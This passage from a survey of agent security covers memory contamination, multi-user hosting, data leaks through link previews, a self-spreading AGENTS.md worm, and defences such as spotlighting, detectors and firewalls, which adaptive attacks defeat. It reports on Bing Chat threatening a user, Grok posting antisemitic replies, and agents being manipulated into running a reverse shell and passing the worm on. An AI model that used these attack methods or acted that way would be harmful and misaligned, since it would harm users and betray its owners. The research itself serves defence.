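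In an example from Chen and colleagues, a supplier's document gives a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details as a preference but leaves out the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into the wrong account. They present the document as an attack, but an honest supplier with a temporary bank account could cause the same error.

### Harm with no attacker

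Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied what happens when memory fills up with ordinary work. They describe an assistant that handles email and scheduling at a medical practice. Over several months, it stores notes about patient A's diabetes treatment and family history of heart disease. Patient B, who also has diabetes, then asks about medication. The memory system retrieves patient A's notes because they are relevant, and the assistant includes some of their contents in its reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call this temporal memory contamination.

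Counting such errors over time would be a misleading way to measure the effect of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive as the company got into trouble.

They therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory. They saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything new. The agent answered each request twice, once with memory and once without. For a request x and a memory system a that has seen ℓ interactions, Uₐ(x, ℓ) is 1 if all of these hold, and 0 otherwise:

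- An AI judge finds the answer with memory unsafe, for instance because it leaks private data or makes an unauthorised promise.
- The judge finds the answer without memory safe.
- The unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved from memory.

The memory-induced violation rate is the average over the set of requests T:

qₐ(ℓ) = (1/|T|) · Σ Uₐ(x, ℓ), summed over all x in T

If memory causes 12 violations in 40 requests, the rate is 0.3.

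The researchers tested eight memory systems on the Enron mail and on two invented settings, a medical practice and a university registrar. The rate usually rose as memory filled up. In the invented settings, it reached about 0.3–0.5 for systems that search widely through old material but stayed around 0.1–0.2 for one that keeps only the most recent items. It was lower on the Enron mail, at 0.05–0.15. Shuffling the order of the interactions changed the rates for some systems but didn't remove the rise, so the rise seems to come mainly from what is in memory, not the order in which it arrived.

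Systems that retrieve summaries also tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original text. In one case, the agent had seen one email giving employee A £15,000 in severance pay and another giving employee B £25,000. Its memory summarised these as a range for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose many of the test requests because at least one memory system had failed on them in a pilot, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in practice. Randomly chosen requests still showed the same rise, at a lower level. The judge was also too strict. In a sample that a person checked, only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory were real.

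The rise in the rates as memory grows is probably real, but it may be less steep than it looks. The researchers argue that the judge's mistakes raise the rates equally at every memory size and so can't create a false trend. That is convincing for cases where the judge flagged normal office work, but less so for cases where it misidentified a person's own stored data as someone else's, because a fuller memory creates more opportunities for that mistake.

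### Checking memories before the model answers

This kind of violation happens only after the agent retrieves the wrong memory, so a program can check the retrieved memories before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. It also measures how old the memories are and how closely they match the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspect memories, answer without memory or send the request for verification.

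The monitor caught 97% of the violations in the medical setting and 98% in the university one, but many of its warnings were false alarms. The published scores imply that only about 54% were correct in the medical setting and 40% in the university one. These figures depend on labels from the same overstrict judge, so the true share of correct warnings could be even lower. Dropping a memory unnecessarily may do little harm in a reply about office hours, but the medical assistant could lose a note about the patient's own allergies.

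*MemRiskBench* (2026) found that standard filtering of retrieved memories did worse than no filtering on five small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. That result may not hold for larger models or for a monitor built for the purpose.

### Bad lessons from feedback

An agent can also learn unsafe behavior from a user who praises its risky answers. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memories that mixed good advice with misleading advice, then ran three rounds of related tasks. After each round, the agent stored its own answer. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution.

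By the third round, the models failed in about 80% of cases without this feedback and 88% with it. Telling them to treat memories critically helped on questions but hardly at all on tasks with tools. Giving them web search and a tool for correcting memories helped much more on questions, cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's third-round failures from 55% to 14%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the misleading memories and people reviewed them, so the high failure rates apply to memory that already contains misleading entries.

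### Memory or just more text

All these failures involve extra text in the context window, so any long prompt might cause them. The no-memory baseline in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study can't rule this out, because it removes the text altogether. A better control would put the same text in the prompt without a memory system.

Prompt length alone doesn't explain the results in the medical and university settings well. Most of the memory systems there retrieve only some of what they store, so a fuller memory doesn't have to make the prompt much longer. But it does give the system more material from which it could retrieve something relevant but wrong. The contrast between related and unrelated requests in Pulipaka and colleagues' study also suggests that relevance matters, as does the earlier finding that memories weakened GPT-4o's refusals mainly when they matched the topic of the request.

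There is also some evidence that models are more likely to act on false information in a memory file than in a conversation. Wang and colleagues planted false information either in MEMORY.md or earlier in the same chat. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 80% of cases when the information was in the file and 40% when it was in the chat. The rates for GPT-5.4 were almost the same, at 85% and 83%.

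The results for agents with tools are less clear. In the third round of Xie and colleagues' question tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 55% of cases with the misleading memories and 21% without them. But in the tasks with tools, Qwen3-32B failed in 89% of cases either way, and another Qwen model did slightly worse without memory. The tool tasks seem to have been hard enough to cause nearly all the failures by themselves.

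Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, on 20 programming tasks in which the agent might expose a password or key. They kept the risky note in memory the same and varied the amount of harmless, unrelated material around it from nothing to 20,000 tokens. As this material increased, exposures became more common with every combination of model and agent they tried, though GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw levelled off at 10% (2 of 20 tasks). They suggest that the extra material draws attention away from safety instructions and makes handling passwords seem routine. Ordinary text of the same length might well have the same effect, so this part of the study is closer to a test of long context than of memory.

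Misleading text in a long conversation stops affecting the mail assistant once its owner starts a new one, but a misleading line in MEMORY.md reappears every hour until someone finds and removes it.

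## What changes when the agent is hosted in chat channels and posts in public

How an agent is hosted determines whose messages reach it, when it runs and who sees what it writes. These settings affect its risk even though they don't change the model, the persona or the memory. For example, the same mail assistant is much riskier in a Discord server with 300 members than in a private chat with its owner.

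### Strangers and the owner in one channel

By default, OpenClaw limits strangers' access to the agent. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that most chat channels answer an unknown sender's private message with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. Group chats must be on an approved list, and the agent usually responds in them only when someone mentions it. These settings control who can reach the agent, but anyone admitted can use whatever tools it has. OpenClaw's trust model describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

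The security company Lakera tested what an ordinary member of a Discord channel could achieve. It set up OpenClaw on a clean machine with a small OpenAI model, no extra skills and no connection except Discord. The agent ran with administrator rights on the machine, but the tester had no special rights in the channel.

The agent didn't comply when the tester directly asked it to run a malicious program. Over several more conversations, entries treating the tester as a trusted authority built up in MEMORY.md. The tester then presented the program as a system update, and the agent ran it. This opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can control the machine.

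Lakera doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the test shows only that the attack can work. Lakera also says the program was local, so a real attacker would first have needed to get it onto the machine. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust safety tests that send an agent one message and record the answer, because this agent would have passed such a test.

The most useful change in hosting would have been to give the channel its own agent, with a memory separate from the owner's and no tool for running commands. Removing the administrator rights would have limited what the intruder could reach, though it wouldn't have prevented the deception.

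A list of approved senders also does not fully protect the agent, because a message can contain more than its sender's words. Imperva's *WP Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* reports that OpenClaw could treat instructions in objects inside a chat message as part of the user's message, while the user saw nothing unusual.

### Shared sessions

OpenClaw 2.0 made it much easier to share an agent on purpose. According to TechSpot, an administrator can let other people read a live session, suggest messages or take part fully, with the earlier context included. A sidebar shows who owns each session and who has contributed to it.

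OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes ownership and visibility as "usability features, not security boundaries", though they look a lot like access control. The software may merge messages from several people into one turn, so the transcript can't always show who asked for what.

A session's creator can also make it public. Anyone with the link can then read the conversation without signing in, including messages that arrive later. The public page leaves out the full results of tool calls but includes the agent's replies. If the mail assistant's owner published a session to show a friend how the assistant works, every later summary in that session would be public too.

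By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can also list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. Suppose the owner runs the mail assistant in a private chat and a second agent on the same gateway for a hobby group on Discord. The hobby agent has no access to the mailbox, but a group member could ask it to look through the mail assistant's transcripts, which contain summaries of the owner's mail.

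In February 2026, according to the vulnerability database OSV, OpenClaw's developers prepared a fix for a flaw that could expose one person's transcripts to others sharing the same agent. The fix included a setting to limit what an agent can access. By September, the setting's default allowed access across the whole gateway, and the developers were closing reports that called this default a vulnerability.

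They reason that one gateway serves one owner or one group of people who trust each other. That is defensible, and they state it plainly, but an owner who hasn't read the manual will probably assume that two agents with different names and jobs are separate. United Nations University similarly criticises organisations for deploying OpenClaw, which is designed for a single user, to serve many people.

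For the hobby group, the owner could restrict each agent to its own sessions. It is safer to use a separate gateway, ideally under a separate account on the computer or on another machine. OpenClaw recommends this for people who don't trust each other.

### Running while nobody is watching

A person waiting for an agent's answer is a rough safety check, because they may notice a strange reply and stop the agent. Nobody is waiting for the answer during a scheduled turn. An agent with a heartbeat every 30 minutes takes 16 turns while its owner sleeps for eight hours, and a mistake in the first turn can affect the other 15.

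Approval prompts work poorly for an agent that runs on a timer, and an owner who finds them annoying may turn them off. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenClaw operator who downgraded because they found that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

Scheduled jobs also outlast the conversations where they were set up. In OpenClaw's multi-user mode, an administrator can change any job on the gateway from any chat, including jobs other people created. OpenClaw records who created each job, which helps trace a bad job afterwards, but the job will keep running until someone checks it.

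The restrictions suggested earlier for the hourly mail summary also suit other turns that run on a timer. The agent would wait until somebody is awake before sending, publishing or deleting anything. This would at least have delayed MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

### Links that leak before anyone clicks

When a link appears in Slack, Telegram or Discord, the app often fetches the page to show its title and a picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how an attacker can use these previews to steal data. The attack works like EchoLeak, but with a link preview in place of an image. The attacker plants instructions that lead the agent to send its owner a link with private data in the address, and the chat app requests that address before anyone clicks.

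The chat company's preview service typically sends the request, so a firewall on the owner's machine would log only an ordinary message to Telegram or Slack.

PromptArmor ran a public test site where people could check whether their agents leaked data through link previews. OpenClaw on Telegram did so with its default settings, and TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio. The test shows which combinations of agent and app leak data, but not how often an attacker can get a model to write the link that leaks it.

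The weakness was known well before OpenClaw existed. Willison (2024) relayed a warning about it from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted that apps posting to Slack can turn off previews for each message. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Cowork could email its own user without approval, and opening such an email could load images from outside addresses. An attacker could use those image requests to obtain download links for the user's files.

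Turning off link previews would have closed the Telegram leak. This takes one line in OpenClaw's configuration file, and the owner would lose some thumbnails. Theft would still be possible, but only if the owner clicked a bad link.

### Bing Chat reads about itself

An agent that searches the web can find text about itself, including reports of its earlier answers. Bing Chat, which Microsoft announced in February 2023 as a chatbot that could search the web and summarise the results, was an early case. Its persona had the internal codename Sydney.

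*Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects reports from the Bing chatbot's first days. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posed as an OpenAI developer and got the chatbot to print its instructions, which included a rule that they were confidential and permanent. Other people extracted effectively the same text by different methods, so the model probably hadn't made it up.

Von Hagen tweeted about the document, and later asked Bing Chat what it knew about von Hagen and what its honest opinion was. The screen showed two searches, one for von Hagen's name and one for "Bing Chat". Bing Chat then mentioned the tweet and called von Hagen a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It said its own rules were more important than not harming von Hagen, but added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report von Hagen to the authorities.

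The visible searches make it fairly certain that the model used web results in this answer. According to its instructions, its built-in knowledge stopped in 2021, so it couldn't otherwise have known about a recent tweet. It is less clear that the results caused the hostility, because von Hagen had also asked whether protecting the rules was more important than not harming von Hagen, and that question was likely to lead to an answer about threats.

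The explanations based on training are guesses. Willison suggested, as a theory still in development, that Microsoft might have relied on written instructions instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The leaked document can't show whether this is right, because a developer can use both methods on the same model.

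Microsoft's explanation, in *The new Bing & Edge*, was that the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into unhelpful answers in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Microsoft then limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. It later raised the limits in steps, one of which is recorded in Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. In a follow-up, Microsoft said that internal testing wouldn't typically have turned up such long sessions.

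The limit on conversation length suits some of the incidents, such as a long argument in which Bing Chat insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user to apologise. It probably wouldn't have helped von Hagen, because the hostile reply was probably the first answer in the session. The reply opens with almost the same words as "This is Bing", an introduction that the leaked instructions reserve for the start of a conversation. Keeping search results about Bing Chat out of its context would have suited his case better, but users would have got worse answers to ordinary questions about the product.

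### Grok and the posts above its reply

Bing Chat made its threats in a chat with one person. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also answers in public on the social network X, where its replies become part of the thread. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments there, and a meme of it calling itself "MechaHitler" soon spread.

Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation, which the company posted through Grok's account. xAI tested different versions of the instructions and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

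When a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to match it. According to xAI, they made the bot prioritize earlier posts in the thread over responding responsibly or refusing. Microsoft had described similar mirroring in Bing Chat, but there it was an unwanted tendency of the model, whereas Grok was instructed to do it.

xAI's tests are useful evidence about the instructions, but the company had an interest in the rest of its account. It blamed a software update that brought back obsolete instructions, and stressed that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. However, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect"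 claims. Czopek thinks that training probably played a part as well. A different model might have refused to join in, whatever the instructions were.

Public hosting made the damage worse. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, several hours before that period ended. Pausing public replies then would have cut the incident short. Testing the update on a small share of replies, with people reading them, might have caught the problem earlier.

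The meme then came back to Grok through the web. According to xAI's account, recorded by Willison, users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname. It didn't have one, so it searched the internet, and the results included the "MechaHitler" meme. This is a clearer loop than Bing Chat's, because the question was harmless and the offensive part of the answer came from the search.

xAI responded by adding an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for them. It later extended the instruction with the words "even when asked", which suggests that the first version hadn't been enough. A filter in the search tool could enforce the same rule without relying on the model, but it would need to recognise questions about identity and leave ordinary questions about Grok alone.

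### Agents reading other agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Like Reddit, it has communities, threads and votes. By 29 March it reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). All of this is untrusted content for an agent that visits on a schedule.

The numbers are a poor measure of how many independent agents were taking part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Only about 12% of the registered accounts posted or commented during that study. The site also doesn't check whether an account belongs to an autonomous agent, a closely directed agent or a person.

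*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate posts that agents make on their own from posts that involve a human by looking at their timing. An agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, while human involvement makes the intervals irregular. A reset of the site's login tokens affected the two groups differently, which let the researchers check this method. They found that the widely discussed posts about AI consciousness came from accounts with clear signs of human involvement.

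Posting rhythm is only a partial guide to whether a person or an agent wrote a post, since a person can write one and schedule it. Even a fully automatic agent follows its owner's files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors. It also reports that people got around the site's checks on agents to run spam campaigns and spread posts with embedded prompt injections.

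This evidence is a good reason to doubt that the agents spontaneously formed a society, but it doesn't make the site safer for an agent to read, because a planted instruction works the same way whether a person or a program wrote it. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 86% of first contacts between autonomous agents came from browsing new posts. An attacker can therefore reach an agent by posting something before the agent's next visit, without knowing its name or getting its attention.

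### Instructions that copy themselves

Planted text can also tell an agent to pass the same text on to other agents. Zhang and colleagues built such a worm and tested it on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. An infection has three phases:

1. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared channel to add text to AGENTS.md, its file of operating instructions.
2. The harness loads that file at the start of every session, and the agent carries out the harmful action described in it.
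3. The same text tells the agent to pass it on whenever it replies in a shared channel.

The researchers infected the first agent themselves and then left the agents alone. The text travelled through a link to a web page, a recommended skill, or a direct message containing the whole text. Across 2,250 trials with five models, all three phases succeeded 63% of the time, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5.

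| Route | All three phases succeeded | Success at each further step | Average length of chain (up to five steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

The first column of results covers all five models. The other two columns appear to come from MiniMax M2.5 alone. It is the default model in these experiments and the easiest to infect, so those results are probably too high for the other four models.

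Direct messages spread least well because each agent has to write the text out again, whereas web pages and skills stay the same however many agents pass them on. The wording of a message drifts, and an order from a coordinator turns into a suggestion from a peer. If each step succeeds 74% of the time, about 22% of chains get through five steps (0.74⁵), compared with about 82% if each step succeeds 96% of the time.

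An infected agent could try up to three times in each conversation, with up to eight turns per attempt. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after the last. Once added, the text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts in all 90 trials that included this check.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far such a worm could spread. Suppose each agent meets k others per cycle, each meeting leads to infection with probability p, and owners clean up a share γ of infected agents per cycle. In the long run, the infected share of all agents is

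I = 1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + kp)

The worm survives only if kp, the number of contacts per cycle times the success rate, is greater than γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the share of infections that owners clean up per cycle. If owners clean up 5%, the threshold is about 0.05, or one new infection per infected agent every 19 cycles. With five contacts per cycle, even among Kimi K2.5 agents, 95% end up infected. If owners clean up half the infections per cycle, the figure for Kimi falls to 37%. If each agent also has only one contact per cycle, the worm dies out at the average success rate of 63%.

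Zhang and colleagues project near-saturation of 40,000 MiniMax agents with five contacts each in seven or eight cycles. If each cycle were one half-hourly heartbeat, that would take about four hours.

These projections are much weaker evidence than the trials. They assume that every agent runs the same model and keeps meeting new agents that will talk to it. But on Moltbook, autonomous agents almost never returned a comment, and conversations between them faded after a reply or two, so an agent would rarely get eight turns to persuade another. A link or a skill needs less conversation, so those routes are more worrying. Also, none of the five models is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

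The worm also works on Hermes, the other personal agent, which scans new skills for dangerous commands. Zhang and colleagues' adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

Among the hosting choices they tested, running the agent's tools in a sandbox worked best. It stopped the worm completely, because any change to AGENTS.md disappeared at the end of the session. Blocking dangerous commands kept the harmful commands from running, but agents still passed on the worm's text in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the block. Of 82 configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub and could read, none turned the sandbox on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but TechSpot reports that sandboxing was still off by default in OpenClaw 2.0.

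Owners can also reduce the number of other agents their agent interacts with. OpenClaw lets agents on the same gateway message each other by default, so a worm could spread from an owner's Moltbook agent to the mail assistant if both run on one gateway. A Moltbook agent with its own gateway and no private data would have no mailbox to search and no other agent on the gateway to infect, but it could still post the worm's text back to Moltbook.

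## Filters and firewalls on what enters and leaves the model

The sandbox stopped the worm by discarding its changes to AGENTS.md, but the worm's text still reached the model. Developers can also defend against the text itself by marking outside text, training the model to give it less authority, screening it with a second model, or rewriting it before passing it on.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

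- Delimiting places a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so the marking runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read.

In each version, the developer explains the marking in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

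Hines and colleagues planted an instruction in 1,000 documents, telling the model to abandon its task and answer with a specific word. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, it followed the instruction more than half the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo do much worse on them because the model made decoding mistakes, but it had little effect on GPT-4.

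Those attacks were crude, and spotlighting has done worse in harder tests. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions. Delimiters reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o only from 58% to 42%. OpenClaw also marks outside text with delimiters. Hines and colleagues advise against using them because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them.

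Spotlighting may not work for the reason its inventors intended, which was to give the model a continuous signal of where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a special token into emails every eight characters. This version seemed to work mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instructions. If so, the model may not be treating the text as untrusted at all, and an attack that stays readable when broken up could still work.

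The markers also last only as long as the marked text. In Walsh's attack on an OpenClaw agent, the agent recorded the gist of the emails in its notes but not the markers.

### Training the model to rank its sources

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which gives instructions different authority depending on their source. Willison (2024) noted that the researchers didn't want models to refuse every instruction in outside text, because many are harmless. The model should instead check whether an instruction fits with higher-ranked ones.

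OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user and tool, where "tool" covers anything a tool returns, such as an email. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule in terms of sets. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the responses still allowed after the higher-ranking sources, and Cᵢ the responses that would satisfy source i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that leaves no response at all, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

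If the owner asks for a summary entirely in English and an email contains an instruction to write it entirely in French, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the instruction in the email.

The theft of the bank's letters is harder to rule out this way. The owner asked for a summary, and the delivery notice contained a stranger's instruction to forward some letters. The assistant can do both, so the formula taken literally allows the forwarding. The stranger's instruction creates a conflict only if a higher-ranking source has forbidden the assistant to act on instructions in emails. But if the developer sets that rule, it also applies when the owner wants the assistant to send the school whatever the school requests. OpenAI also trains its models to treat tool results as untrusted, so in practice they are probably stricter than the formula.

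To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rules, tried them out and revised them. They then trained GPT-5 Mini on the results. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5 Mini could not score well by refusing everything.

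After training, the model resolved 94.1% of conflicts correctly on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it resolved 88.2% correctly, up from 63.8%. Its chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71% before training.

Many of these tests involve conflicts between a user and the system or developer, which aren't the mail assistant's main problem. For instructions hidden in tool results, Guo and colleagues report a near-perfect score on an internal test, but its attacks were fixed in advance. Earlier training of this kind was much less effective. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which ready-made attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini 68% and 75% of the time.

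### Detectors

A detector is a separate model, often much smaller than the agent's, that classifies or scores text. If it flags the text, the harness can drop the text or stop the task. Adding a detector requires no change to the agent's model, which makes detectors attractive to anyone who rents that model.

False alarms from a detector can make an agent too unreliable to use. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' AgentDojo test, a detector cut the attack success rate from 58% to 8%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking from 83% to 41%. On another benchmark, τ-bench, it stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 52% to 7%.

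Detectors also miss attacks that look like normal business. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Whether a request for a document is fraudulent may depend on who the owner knows and what they agreed last week, but the detector usually has only the email. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email for a similar reason.

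A high score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that a detector will work well on others. Narisetty and colleagues report that Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of attacks on another test.

MELON, a more elaborate detector, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the owner's request with a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the outside text probably caused it, because the second run doesn't include the owner's request. This avoids judging the wording of an email, but the second run requires extra computation.

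### Firewalls between the model and its tools

A firewall, unlike a detector, can rewrite what passes through it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested two firewalls, each a language model with a fixed prompt.

The Minimizer filters requests to tools. It receives the owner's task, a description of the tool and the data the agent is about to send, and returns only the data the task needs. If the mail assistant included a bank balance in a search for the museum's opening hours, the Minimizer should remove the balance.

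The Sanitizer receives the owner's task and a tool's result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like a planted instruction. The agent's model receives only the rewritten version. In the theft of the bank's letters, the Sanitizer should have kept the delivery date and removed the request to forward mail.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o, in percent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
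|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 50 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 72 | 56 | 42 |
| Detector | 41 | 21 | 8 |
| Minimizer | 70 | 50 | 18 |
| Sanitizer | 74 | 69 | 0 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58 | 59 | 0 |

The Minimizer mainly stops data theft, and it sometimes removes details that the task requires. Adding it to the Sanitizer did not measurably improve security here and clearly reduced useful work. The Sanitizer's effect on useful work is less certain. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer, but blamed removed content for only two. The system produced 2.67 times as much output text as the undefended agent because the Sanitizer has to write out every tool result again.

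Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the perfect security score partly as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy. They also found faults in the benchmarks. AgentDojo sometimes overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent would have failed even if it had ignored the attack. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection when the agent hadn't chosen them. Without that fault, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 9% of the time instead of 74%.

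They then tried stronger attacks on the Sanitizer, using AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. The standard attacks still failed. Ready-made deceptive attacks succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an attacker program that revised its text over ten rounds brought the total to 30%. In the same test, attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and delete injections.

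The Sanitizer is vulnerable because it is a language model and must read the stranger's text. The Minimizer is harder for a stranger to reach, since it receives outside text only when the agent has copied that text into a request. Neither protects much against a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a wrong account number on an invoice.

OpenAI's Safe Url is a narrower check on what leaves ChatGPT. It is designed to detect when a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. This kind of check suits the leaks through images and link previews.

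Cleaning tool results works best when the agent doesn't need to follow instructions in them. In their survey of prompt injection research, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that require following such instructions, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

### Turning free text into a fixed format

Messages from other agents are a particular problem for a cleaning firewall, because negotiation consists largely of requests and persuasion. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, convert such messages into a form with fixed fields. Suppose the owner's assistant is booking a trip through a travel company's agent:

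1. A language model turns the company's message into fields such as room type, price per night and dates.
2. Ordinary program code checks every field against a list. A price has to be a number and a room type has to be one of the permitted types. The code deletes everything else.
3. Some values, such as hotel names, can't be listed in advance. The code replaces each with a label like "hotel_1" and restores the real name when the assistant replies.

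Planted text may fool the model in the first step, but it can pass on only permitted fields with permitted values. It can't pass on a claim that the offer expires in ten minutes, or the text of a worm, because there is no field for either.

A second firewall sits between the assistant and the owner's data and limits what the assistant receives by making the data less precise. A home address becomes "Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". This firewall never receives the other agent's messages, so the other agent can't manipulate it.

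Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both firewalls with 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. For GPT-5, the firewalls cut the success rate of attempts to extract private information from 85% to 10%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant's choices or actions from 60% to 3%. On travel tasks, the fixed format alone cut successful manipulation from 55% to 1%. Making data less precise worked much better than allowing or blocking each item. In a comparison on two of the travel users, an allow-or-block filter leaked private information in 67% of attacks, compared with 5.5% for the two firewalls.

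The firewalls reduced task performance only slightly. In the privacy tests on travel planning, GPT-5 covered 96% of the required parts of a trip with the firewalls, down from 97% without them, and its plans received slightly better ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell by about four points. Each firewall adds one short model call per turn.

In about three quarters of the remaining manipulation failures, the other agent steered the assistant's choices, mostly in insurance. It offered a real product that the user didn't need, and the offer passed because it fitted the format. A false but plausible price would also pass. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall might make fraud harder to spot, because it removes pushy wording that could make the assistant suspicious.

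The approach also needs a subject whose vocabulary someone can list. The three sets of fields each had between 112 and 217 entries, which a language model drew up from sample conversations. Such a list might work for delivery notices or hotel bookings, but not for a museum's website, a parent's letter or most of Moltbook. The mail assistant's owner could use a fixed format for a few routine kinds of messages but would need something else for the rest.

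### What happens when attackers adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported attacks on 12 published defences, adapting the attacks to each one (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, though most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. The table gives the results for eight defences against prompt injection.

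| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success rate with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text, or repeating the user's request after it | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training against known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running the agent twice | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

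Fixed attacks on the same benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other four defences, two of them designed to stop users' own harmful requests, did no better than those in the table. The more than 500 participants in a competition collectively broke every defence they were given.

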